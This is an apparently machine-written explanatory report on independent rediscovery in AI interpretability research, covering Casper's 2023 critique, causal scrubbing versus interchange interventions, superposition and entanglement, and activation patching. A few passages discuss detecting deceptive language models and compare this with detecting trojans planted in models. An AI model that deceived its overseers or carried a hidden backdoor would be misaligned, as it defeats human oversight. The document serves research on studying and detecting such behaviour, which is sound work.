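# Independent rediscovery in alignment research: wasted effort or productive reframing

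## The charge of reinvention and the replies to it

Independent rediscovery happens when researchers arrive at an existing result or method without having taken it from the earlier work. AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence do what its developers and users intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from causing disasters. In this field, rediscovery usually comes up as a complaint. Researchers in older fields have often told alignment researchers that their findings were already in print under other names. Those who study the insides of neural networks have faced this complaint the most. Some of them accept it, while others reply that rediscovery has its own uses.

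Independent rediscovery differs from informed reuse, in which researchers knowingly take up an earlier idea and cite it, perhaps in a new setting or at a new scale. Reframing means restating an existing idea in new terms that suggest different questions, uses or experiments. People can reframe an idea with or without knowing its history, and much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish the two cases.

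### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text is converted to numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which stay fixed after training, then passes the result to the next layer. The vector of numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input is called an activation. In a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, the activation at one layer for one word may contain several thousand numbers. Anyone with access to the model can record all of these numbers and change them while the model runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but nobody designed the numbers to mean anything in particular.

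A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the sentence being in French, the noun being plural or the text being about a cat. Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The simplest way to look for one is a probe, a classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain. For example, a researcher might record the activation vector *h* for each of ten thousand sentences, half of them about cats, then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the cat sentences and negative for the others. If the classifier also works on new sentences, *h* contained information about cats, but the model may not have used that information, and *w* may not be its only cat direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an explainer for lay readers, warns that a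 model may have separate concepts for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and that a probe may be biased towards whichever contexts the researchers tested.

Single neurons are worse. One neuron, which supplies one number in the vector, often responds to several unrelated things, a nuisance that researchers call polysemanticity. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if one tolerates a little overlap. Suppose that an activation is a sum of *m* feature directions *v*, each of length 1, with strengths *a*, and that *m* is larger than *d*:

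*h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ*

Reading off feature *i* with a dot product then gives

*vᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)*

The sum on the right is interference from the other features, and it stays small as long as few of them are active together. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a dot product of −½ between any two. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. When all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so none of the features can be read. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent, such as cats, which most text doesn't mention.

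Probes and the idea behind superposition both have longer histories than many of their current users learned from introductory reading. Popular guides to the subject often start their account of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022.

### Two communities, one subject

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how that came about. Both come from academic research on natural language processing (NLP), so they are describing a history they took part in, though their account is generous.

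NLP interpretability, the older academic study of the internals of language models, dates from about 2016. Researchers at first mostly studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, then drew many more people to the field. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own track. By then these researchers had trained probes for grammatical information, looked for syntax in attention maps (tables of how strongly a model draws on each word of its input), linked single neurons to sentiment and done arithmetic with word vectors. They had also argued about whether correlations are evidence of causation and how powerful a probe can be before its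 results stop being informative.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by the computations inside it, began in computer vision, which was then the centre of machine learning. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers in the 2020 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. To vision researchers, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer, and several critical papers had begun to undermine trust in them. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, knew the established methods and coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his team's reframing apart from saliency. The team wanted to use the weights between neurons to explain how the neurons compute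 what they do, and called the small sub-networks that do a recognisable job "circuits". Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this approach crucial and new within vision.

Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 they began publishing reports on language instead of images. They described their aim as reverse engineering, like a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. An early finding was about induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", some attention heads look for an earlier "A", others attend to whatever followed it, and the model predicts "B". Academics had already described single attention heads that behaved predictably. This finding went further by explaining a behaviour through the interaction of a pair of heads, and it excited academics too. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe see the group's goals and methods as a direct continuation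 of work that NLP researchers already had under way and that the group had not engaged with.

Their explanation is social. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know the community existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken the academics' silence for indifference. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda offered no strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and said that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out a well-known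 paper that relied on it, so it is hard to find a technical principle behind his boundary. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with that from another to measure the effect on the output.

The complaints became public once the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to "reinvent" probing. Tim Davidson found it both exciting and worrying to watch the community "rediscover" certain curved structures in activations, and recommended earlier work that would let researchers skip some steps. These social media posts are good evidence that specialists recognised what they were reading, but very poor evidence of how much effort anyone wasted.

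Meanwhile the word had come loose from its meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its input to its output;
- any research on a network's internals, including purely correlational probing;
- any research by people who came in through the mechanistic interpretability community or the alignment community around it;
- any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

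An academic paper could meet the strictest of these definitions and still not count as mechanistic because of who had written it. That changed when academics adopted the label themselves. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the label had attracted students and grant money.

### Casper's charge

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist then at MIT and himself an AI safety researcher, argued that interpretability researchers in the safety community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. He held that reverse engineering a network amounts to program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), that machine-learning researchers had long studied polysemanticity and superposition as entanglement, and that some searches for circuits were a form of network compression. He also held that catching a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem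 as catching a trojan (a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model), and that one new method for detecting dishonesty was a known kind of probing.

He was less concerned about missing citations than about two groups working on the same problem in different vocabularies. Someone who had learned to search for "superposition" would not find the papers on "entanglement", and he said the difference in terms had confused and limited him. He also thought the separation had kept useful tools from safety researchers. In his judgement, research on entanglement had produced several valuable methods for training networks that are easier to interpret from the start, while the safety community had produced none. That community was small, with close personal ties and its own forum, and he expected wider reading to lead its members to pursue more varied approaches.

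A survey that Casper co-wrote gives a rough idea of how much of the research came from the safety community. Of its 21 subsections on ways of studying networks' internals, one dealt with circuits, and only four drew in significant part on the safety community's work. Safety researchers therefore had a large outside literature to read, though the survey doesn't show how much of it they needed. The counts also depend on how Casper and his colleagues chose to divide the subject.

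Casper also objected to advice he had often heard people in the community give to juniors, which was to skip most of the literature and start on a project. He agreed that nothing replaces working on a project, but he thought that people who did little else would become insular and develop blind spots.

The charge is weakest in its choice of verbs, because reinventing an idea implies not knowing of it, and someone who renames an idea may already know it. Casper himself granted that the people who brought "superposition" into interpretability seemed to be aware of the work on entanglement. If so, they did not rediscover the idea, and their failing was in citation and wording.

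### What his readers answered

One reader replied that Casper had described something normal. Large fields contain groups that work on the same topic with different terms and habits of thought, and people manage by remembering that the others use another name. The difference in perspective often helps, and separate names can preserve separate interpretations even when two ideas are formally equivalent. The reader considered it a real problem when a group has cut itself off and its private vocabulary wastes effort and confuses people, but thought most of Casper's evidence would fit a healthy field equally well. To show isolation, Casper would have to name work that was presented as new and the earlier paper that contained it, or give a real example of avoidable confusion.

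That is a fair demand, and Casper's testimony about his own confusion only partly meets it. It also favours those who defend rediscovery, because researchers do not publish how many months they would have saved by reading earlier work, so there is little evidence of wasted effort.

The same reader doubted that anyone could produce an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's papers on superposition and ran similar experiments. People working on the same topic are seldom doing the same technical work. With hindsight, a critic can find a forerunner for almost any paper, and complaining that a favourite paper wasn't cited is a standing joke among academics. On this view, critics should compare the detailed content of the papers, and even where the experiments are the same, repeating them is useful.

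In a side exchange, another reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about what a network computes, had repeated work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the method's developers answered that they had known this work well, thought their own was importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite it. Someone looking only at the list of references could not have distinguished this omission from independent rediscovery.

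A bolder reply was that reinvention is not a loss, because rebuilding a method teaches someone how to develop methods in general, which adopting a ready-made one does not. This is surely right about learning, but students get the same training by attempting a known problem before they read the answer, so existing answers don't need to be kept from them.

### The case for reframing

The most considered defence against the charge of reinvention is that reframing can be useful. Nobody immediately sees everything that follows from the knowledge and evidence they already have. Even if a new formulation adds no facts, it may make it easier to see consequences that were hard to derive from the old one. The standard example comes from mechanics.

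Take a pendulum, a weight of mass *m* on a rigid rod of length *l*. In Newton's formulation one writes an equation of force and acceleration for the horizontal direction and another for the vertical. Both contain the unknown tension in the rod, which one then has to eliminate. In the formulation that Joseph-Louis Lagrange published in the eighteenth century, one picks a convenient coordinate, here the angle *θ*, and writes down a single quantity, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

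*L = ½ml²θ̇² + mgl cos θ*

One general rule, *d/dt(∂L/∂θ̇) = ∂L/∂θ*, turns this into the equation of motion, *θ̈ = −(g/l) sin θ*. The pendulum swings exactly as Newton's equations require, but the tension never appears, and for machines with many joints this saves a lot of work. The restatement later proved even more useful, in ways Lagrange did not foresee. His rule is equivalent to the statement that the actual path makes the action, the total of *L* over time, stationary under small changes of path. Physicists could use that principle in quantum theory, where Newton's forces were much less help. William Rowan Hamilton introduced this form of the action only in 1834, two decades after Lagrange's death, and Lagrange had thought of the action principle of his own day as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

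North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, observes that people usually treat the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics as notational variants of one theory, but points to mathematical and metaphysical differences that may make them distinct theories. If they are distinct, mechanics is a weaker example of how much one can gain by rewording alone.

A larger problem with using the example to defend rediscovery is that Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly, and Hamilton knew both Newton's and Lagrange's. Their work was excellent, but it reframed what they had read, so in this report's terms it was informed reuse. The example is strong evidence for the value of restating old ideas in new ways, but it gives no reason to think that being unaware of the earlier work helps. Informed reuse may even be preferable, because when an author explains how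 a new formulation relates to the old one, readers who know the old one can connect the two and judge whether the new one is worth their time.

Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it is reliably good, and the general argument did not persuade him that the cases on his own list were beneficial. In his view, the work on superposition had confused the vocabulary and divided generations of researchers. He thought researchers studying circuits had put unproductive effort into toy problems because they had not recognised the task as program synthesis or acknowledged its known difficulties. He asked for a defence specific to those literatures and was told that the burden of proof lay with him. The exchange stalled because each side was waiting for the other to give specifics.

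### The divide in 2025 and 2026

The two communities have since drawn closer. The programme for the ICML (2024) workshop on mechanistic interpretability listed Saphra and Geiger on a panel with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. The co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) included Casper, Nanda and several researchers from Anthropic. In August 2025 Anthropic and the company Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper for that meeting, discusses people who doubt or dismiss interpretability as a whole, no matter who does it.

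The broad use of "mechanistic" is now largely accepted. The organisers' call for papers, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates' *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), welcomed anything that helps people understand neural networks through their internal states. According to *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a note for newcomers to AI safety, "mech interp" now covers any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand a model's behaviour, and people use "ambitious mech interp" for the older meaning. One commenter there thought it perverse to apply the term to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. The note was written because newcomers are likely to misread older claims that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model. The confusion of vocabularies that Casper described can therefore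 also arise within one community when its usage changes.

The disagreement is now within the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, planned the 2026 ICML workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous meeting had more than 600 attendees. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team reported that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. The team claims no originality for these ideas and credits academics as well as safety researchers. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, likewise lists as a recent lesson that probes beat fancier techniques, though NLP researchers had been training probes since 2016.

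Casper's criticism has moved from reinvention to usefulness. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) reports, at second hand, that he considers mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety. Whether the field's methods are new or borrowed does not settle that criticism, because a method's originality does not determine its usefulness.

### Three benefits and a test

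Defenders of rediscovery can claim three benefits. It may provide independent confirmation, since two groups who have not read each other's work are less likely to make the same mistake. It may produce a new framing that lets people scale up an idea that had gone unused in its old form. And it may free researchers from a subfield's assumptions, so that they try approaches the experts had abandoned.

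These benefits count in favour of rediscovery only if they depended on not knowing the earlier work. If informed reuse would have brought them too, the ignorance contributed nothing to offset whatever time or effort it wasted. New framings look doubtful by this standard, since neither Lagrange nor Olah needed to be ignorant of what he was replacing. Confirmation is a stronger case, because people who know the expected answer may steer towards it, though informed researchers can also confirm a result by deliberately replicating it. Freedom from assumptions depends most directly on ignorance but is the hardest to check, because nobody can compare the same researcher with and without knowledge of the earlier work. One can still establish who knew what and when, what the later work added, and whether somebody who had read the older papers could have added it.

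## Deciding whether two results are the same and whether the second was independent

To accuse researchers of rediscovery is to claim that their result is the same as an earlier one and that they reached it independently. Critics usually argue for the first claim and assume the second. In most of the examples that Casper and his readers gave, at least one of the claims does not hold, so those examples are poor evidence of how ignorance of earlier work harms or helps research.

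Sameness comes in degrees, and it helps to separate three:

- the same procedure, where two recipes lead people through the same operations whatever they call them;
- the same problem with a different method, where both groups want the same thing but their methods can give different answers in the same case;
- a loose analogy, where the tasks resemble each other but a solution to one would not solve the other.

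Later authors may not have known of the earlier work, may have known of it without citing it, or may have cited it. They can have rediscovered a procedure or result independently only if they did not already know of it. If they knew of it and left it out, they made a scholarly mistake.

### Two ways to test an explanation

The best-documented case is causal scrubbing, which closely resembles an earlier method by Atticus Geiger and his colleagues at Stanford. Both methods use activation patching to test a hypothesis about how a network arrives at its answers.

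Geiger's group explains its method in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* with a small network that adds three numbers perfectly. The question is how it adds them. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal *S*, keeps the third number separately, then adds the two. Suppose that the subtotal sits in a part of the network called L3 and the third number in a part called L1. The test for L3 goes as follows:

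1. Work through the hypothesis by hand on the input [1, 3, 5]. The subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Do the same for [4, 5, 6]. The subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Return to [1, 3, 5], but replace its subtotal with the 9 from the other input. The answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the matching change in the network: record the activation at L3 for [4, 5, 6] and insert it while the network processes [1, 3, 5].
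5. Compare the answers. If the network also gives 14, that is evidence that L3 holds the subtotal.

Had L3 held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would have given 1 + 11 = 12. The test can therefore distinguish between two networks that both add perfectly. The group calls the swap an interchange intervention, and it scores a hypothesis by how often the two answers agree over many pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*:

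*accuracy = P[ N(b, with L3 taken from s) = H(b, with S taken from s) ]*

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and three colleagues had already used interchange interventions, which replace some of a model's activations on one input with those from another. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and concentrated on swaps that changed the answer because a swap that leaves it unchanged is a weak test.

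Geiger's group took its theory from earlier work on causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and others had developed that theory without neural networks in mind. The group cited them and applied the theory to neural networks, so its method is a good example of informed reuse.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to replace researchers' ad hoc judgements with a standard test. The method also starts from a hypothesis, but it makes every swap that the hypothesis doesn't rule out.

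Suppose the input is again three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. The third number and part C are irrelevant. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input and (8, 0, 4) as another. Researchers can replace A's activation with the one from the other input, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They cannot do this with B, because 6 passes the check and 0 fails it. They can replace C's activation with one from any input.

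The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step and choosing separately for each path through the network. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not hurt performance. The team tried the algorithm on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They set 100% as the network's normal performance and 0% as its score against shuffled labels. Under the full hypothesis, the network recovered 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, the simplest account recovered only 35%, and the team raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more routes.

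### Where the two methods disagree

In 2023, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared the two methods and a third in detail. Garriga-Alonso had helped to develop causal scrubbing, and Geiger gave feedback on the comparison. The three researchers found that both methods use the same basic operation, which Geiger's group calls an interchange intervention and Redwood calls a resampling ablation. However, the complete tests differ, and each accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

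One of their examples is an explanation that carries the whole input from step to step. For the adding network, such an explanation might be that L1 and L3 each hold a full copy of the input, and that the last step adds the first two numbers from L1 to the third from L3. This is wrong, but causal scrubbing accepts it. Two different inputs never agree at any step of the explanation, so each activation can only be replaced with itself, and performance can't fall. Geiger's method rejects the explanation because, when L3 is taken from [4, 5, 6] and everything else from [1, 3, 5], the explanation gives 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 but the network gives 14.

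In an opposite example, a network has five identical units that each check whether the input is between 5 and 10, and its output follows the majority. Someone wrongly proposes that two units check only whether the input is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both, with the network answering "yes" whenever at least four units' conditions are met. Early versions of Geiger's method changed one unit at a time. Changing one unit doesn't change the majority, so the network's answer stays the same. The answer under the false explanation also stays the same, so that explanation gets a perfect score.

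Causal scrubbing changes all five units together. Let the possible inputs be 1, 7 and 18, equally likely, so that the real network says "yes" one time in three. When the reference input is 7, a unit that supposedly checks "at least 5" may take its activation from 7 or 18, and with 18 it votes "no". A unit that supposedly checks "at most 10" may take its activation from 7 or 1, and with 1 it also votes "no". The fifth unit always votes "yes", so the majority says "yes" if at least two of the other four do:

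*P(yes | 7) = (6 + 4 + 1)/16 = 11/16*

The scrubbed network always outputs "no" for 1 and 18. Overall, it outputs "yes" with probability 11/48, compared with 16/48 for the real network, and this mismatch shows that the explanation is false.

Later versions of Geiger's method change several units at once and catch this error too. Causal scrubbing can still be stricter in some cases because it chooses inputs separately for each path, so it can mix more of them in one run, though its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Both methods compare only final outputs, so they can accept an explanation with invented steps that don't affect the output.

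People who knew both methods had trouble deciding how similar they were. One commenter on Redwood's post called Geiger's method a pretty different algorithm for a related problem. Another, who went on to co-write the comparison, listed four differences and considered them all implementation details. He later withdrew part of the list, because Geiger's newer papers had removed one difference and he had overlooked the effect of treating each path separately. The comparison supports treating the swap as the same procedure in both, and the complete tests as different methods for the same problem.

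Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from the Stanford side in *Causal Abstraction*. They describe Redwood's swaps as interchange interventions between inputs that agree on a variable in the hypothesis, and note that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose those inputs and never intervenes on it. But they also express sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and many other methods in the language of causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) goes further and treats interchange interventions as a special case of the ordinary interventions of causal theory. Being able to describe two methods in one vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that they are the same, since a vocabulary this general can describe almost any experiment on a network's internals.

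### What the Redwood team knew

The related-work section of Redwood's post covers other ways of removing or replacing parts of a network, but not Geiger's papers. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, also omits them from its related-work section. Both documents credit other researchers generously, including those whose circuit analysis strongly inspired the method.

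Causal scrubbing, however, does not count as an independent rediscovery. One of the team admitted in a comment under Casper's post that they had known Geiger's work and apparently forgot to cite it. He hoped the forthcoming paper would correct this.

A team can know a paper before writing up a method and still have devised the method before reading it. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev may have meant something like this when they described the lines of work they compared as mostly independent. Dated notes could show which came first, but without them the case can't support any claim about the benefits of not knowing the earlier work.

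It does offer some evidence that people who know an earlier method can still build a different one. One of the developers later wrote that the main contribution was a single number for a whole explanation, and that he saw no simpler way to get it than applying every permitted swap at once. He also admitted that he had been wrong to think he knew what the number meant. The low scores still helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and he was glad they did. The team had read the earlier work, so even if this was a benefit, it did not come from independent rediscovery.

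### Superposition, entanglement and word senses

In *EIS V*, the 2023 post where he made his charge of reinvention, Casper equated "polysemanticity and superposition" with "entanglement". He traced the term "entanglement" to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and the rough idea to 2007. A representation is entangled if its units mix several of the factors that vary in the data, such as an object's shape and colour.

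The equation holds fairly well for polysemantic neurons but is less accurate for superposition. Suppose that two neurons represent two features with strengths *a₁* and *a₂*:

*h₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, h₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2*

Each neuron responds to both features, so the representation is entangled. But *(h₁ + h₂)/√2* recovers *a₁* exactly, and *(h₁ − h₂)/√2* recovers *a₂*. There are as many dimensions as features, the features don't interfere, and there is no superposition. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation could separate all of them. Superposition is only one possible cause of entanglement, so a paper on entanglement may not address superposition at all.

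Research aims differed too. Most papers on entanglement study autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Casper granted this but did not see why it mattered. It affects whether the results are the same if the older researchers were mainly training new networks to have tidy units, while Olah's group wanted to understand networks that other people had already trained. The two literatures share a problem but mostly differ in method, so the reader who doubted that any older paper made the same points as Anthropic's superposition papers had a good case about entanglement.

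Two other forerunners on Casper's list come closer. By his account, Simon Thorpe wrote in 1989 about "distributed coding", in which a representation can hold more distinct concepts than it has dimensions. That is the central claim of the superposition hypothesis, though it comes without the later experiments on trained networks. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, for words with several meanings. They called such words "polysemous" and said that the senses lie in "superposition" within the embedding. For example, the vector for "bank" would be approximately

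*v(bank) ≈ α·v(bank of a river) + β·v(bank for money)*

This has the same form as the sum of feature directions that researchers now use to describe activations. Arora's group applied it only to fixed vectors, one for each word, whereas the later hypothesis covers any features a network represents. Of the comparisons in the post, this is the strongest candidate for the same idea under the same name.

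The evidence about whether Olah's group knew of these forerunners is clearer for some than for others. In 2017 the group described neurons that responded to unrelated things, and in 2020 it called them "polysemantic" and used the word "superposition". According to Casper, the 2020 article mentioned the research on entanglement without citing any of it, and a 2022 paper by the same circle discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. This fits his concession that the authors seemed to know of the entanglement research. Casper knew of no use of "superposition" in this sense before Arora's, but he gave no evidence on whether Olah's group had read that paper. The group's use of the word could be a rediscovery, a borrowing or a coincidence of wording.

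Casper also criticized the 2022 paper on the softmax linear unit, which makes neurons in a layer compete so that fewer of them respond at once. He pointed out that competition between neurons was an old remedy for entanglement, and that even AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, had used a form of it. He objected that the paper contained very little discussion of this earlier work, which made the technique look newer than it was. The general mechanism was old, but AlexNet's procedure differed from the softmax linear unit.

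### Program synthesis and other comparisons

Casper divided circuit analysis into proposing a hypothesis and testing it, and considered causal scrubbing promising for testing. He argued that proposing a hypothesis is very much like program synthesis when researchers work from a network's inputs and outputs, and like translation between programming languages when they work from its weights. Both were established fields whose methods didn't scale to large problems. He expected researchers who analysed toy networks by hand to run into the same difficulties, and recommended existing techniques that turn networks into decision trees or short programs.

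One commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word for it. He is right about the word, because a program synthesiser can stop at any program that meets the specification, while someone analysing a circuit wants the program that the network actually runs. For the adding network, (*x* + *y*) + *z* and *x* + (*y* + *z*) are equally good answers to a synthesis problem, but only one of them explains the network. Translation from the weights is closer to circuit analysis, because a translator has to start from a particular program. But Casper named no circuit analysis that repeated a result from either field.

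He did not know of anyone in the safety community who had pointed out the connection before. That suggests the community was unaware of a related field with useful warnings, not of an earlier version of the same result. The same commenter added that toy problems have often led to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper agreed but replied that six years of circuit analysis had not yet shown a clear trend towards competitive engineering.

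His comparison with network compression is more exact. Some researchers looked for parts of a network that they could remove without hurting performance, and engineers do much the same when they prune a network to make it smaller. Casper's warning came from a 2020 experiment in which Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues got randomly initialised networks to perform a task just by removing weights. A subnetwork that performs a task in isolation may therefore not play that role inside the full network. When asked why such subnetworks should not generalise, Casper conceded that they might, but kept to the narrower point about isolation. The two procedures are nearly the same but serve different purposes, and the older experiment is useful because it shows how the new use can go wrong.

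A commenter disputed Casper's comparison of deceptive models with trojans. The commenter argued that trojan detectors test for a sharp change in behaviour when a cue appears, while deception depends on how a model reasons and may not produce such a change. If so, a good trojan detector could miss a deceptive model, and the two problems are analogous rather than the same. Casper said that many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans, so he did not think the community had overlooked it.

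### Finite factored sets

One of Casper's readers added finite factored sets to the list. This is a mathematical framework by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. The usual approach to causal inference, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, starts from given variables and tries to find out which ones influence others. Garrabrant was dissatisfied with having to take the variables as given. In a newsletter summary of the work, Rohin Shah explained the motive with the example of deep learning, where a network learns its own features and one would like to infer causal relations between them.

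The framework starts from a set of possible worlds and ways of splitting it into independent factors. For example, the four possible results of two coin tosses can be split by the first toss, *X*, and the second toss, *Y*. A third property, *Z*, records whether the tosses differ. The history of a property is the set of factors needed to work it out, so *X* has the history {*X*} and *Z* has the history {*X*, *Y*}, which places *X* earlier than *Z*. But the four results can equally well be split by *X* and *Z*, which makes *Y* the derived property, so the set of worlds alone does not determine the right variables.

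Two properties are orthogonal if their histories do not overlap. The histories of *X* and *Z* do overlap, so the two are not orthogonal, even though they are statistically independent when the second coin is fair. With a biased coin, they are no longer independent. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) proves more generally that conditional orthogonality is equivalent to conditional independence in all probability distributions on the factored set. The paper presents this result as a counterpart to d-separation, Pearl's rule for reading independence off a graph, and describes its framework as inspired by Pearl but formally quite different.

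The reader complained that academics already had a field for this question, called causal representation learning, which tries to find causal variables in raw data such as images. He had not seen any post on finite factored sets mention it. Another reader looked at the survey he had linked and asked where it contained Garrabrant's framework. The first reader answered that it didn't, and that he regarded the two as distinct approaches to the same question. He claimed that someone who has not read hundreds of other researchers on a question is unlikely to add anything new to it.

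The odds are a fair reason to read first, but they don't show what happened in this case. *Factored space models* (2024), which develops the framework further, defines a form of independence that also handles variables that fully determine one another, where d-separation falls short. Such variables are common when a system is described at several levels of detail, so the extension is clearly useful. *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* (2023) asked about the connection on LessWrong a month before Casper's post, so someone in the community had already linked the two subjects, regardless of what Garrabrant had read.

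None of these cases has both a matching procedure or result and evidence that the later authors did not know about the earlier work. Arora's use of "superposition" remains the most likely candidate for independent rediscovery.

| Later work | Earlier work | Sameness | What the later authors knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps in causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Same procedure | Knew, did not cite |
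| Causal scrubbing as a complete test | Geiger's complete test | Same problem, different method | Knew, did not cite |
| Polysemantic neurons | Entanglement | Same problem, mostly different methods | Apparently knew; cited little at first, more by 2022 |
| Superposition | Entanglement | Related problem; superposition is one possible cause | Apparently knew; cited little at first, more by 2022 |
| Superposition | Distributed coding (Thorpe) | Same central claim, different experiments | Unknown |
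| Superposition | Superposition of word senses (Arora and colleagues) | Same form, applied more broadly | Unknown |
| Softmax linear unit | Competition between neurons | Same general mechanism, different procedure | Unknown |
| Circuit analysis | Program synthesis | Loose analogy; closer for translation from weights | Probably did not know of the connection |
| Searching for parts to scrub away | Network compression | Nearly the same procedure, different purpose | Unknown |
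| Detecting deceptive models | Detecting trojans | Loose analogy | Many knew |
| Finite factored sets | Pearl's causal inference | Related problem, different method | Knew and acknowledged |
| Finite factored sets | Causal representation learning | Same problem, different method | Unknown |

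## Activation patching: one intervention under several names

The swap that Geiger's group and Redwood Research both used is among the most common experiments in mechanistic interpretability. Most people call it activation patching, but other researchers have called it causal mediation analysis, an interchange intervention or causal tracing, and a refinement of it is called path patching. Despite the different names, the teams' citations suggest that few of them came up with the idea independently, because nearly every team knew the work it was building on.

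### One swap, step by step

Take the text "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". A competent language model continues with "Mary". A researcher who wants to know which parts of the network carry the information that picks out Mary can do the following:

1. Run the model on this text, the clean prompt, and record its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one name: "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to". The right continuation is now "John".
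3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. This might be the output of one attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. The rest of the network then computes as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "John" towards "Mary".
5. Repeat with other activations.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With *L* = logit(Mary) − logit(John), the causal effect of an activation *a* is

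*effect(a) = L(corrupted prompt, with a from the clean run) − L(corrupted prompt)*

and researchers average it over many pairs of prompts.

Suppose that *L* is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Mary is then about 20 times as likely as John on the clean prompt, and the ratio is reversed on the corrupted one. If swapping one head's output raises *L* from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, a third of the total gap of 6. If swapping another head's output leaves *L* at −3, that head alone accounts for none of the gap between these two prompts.

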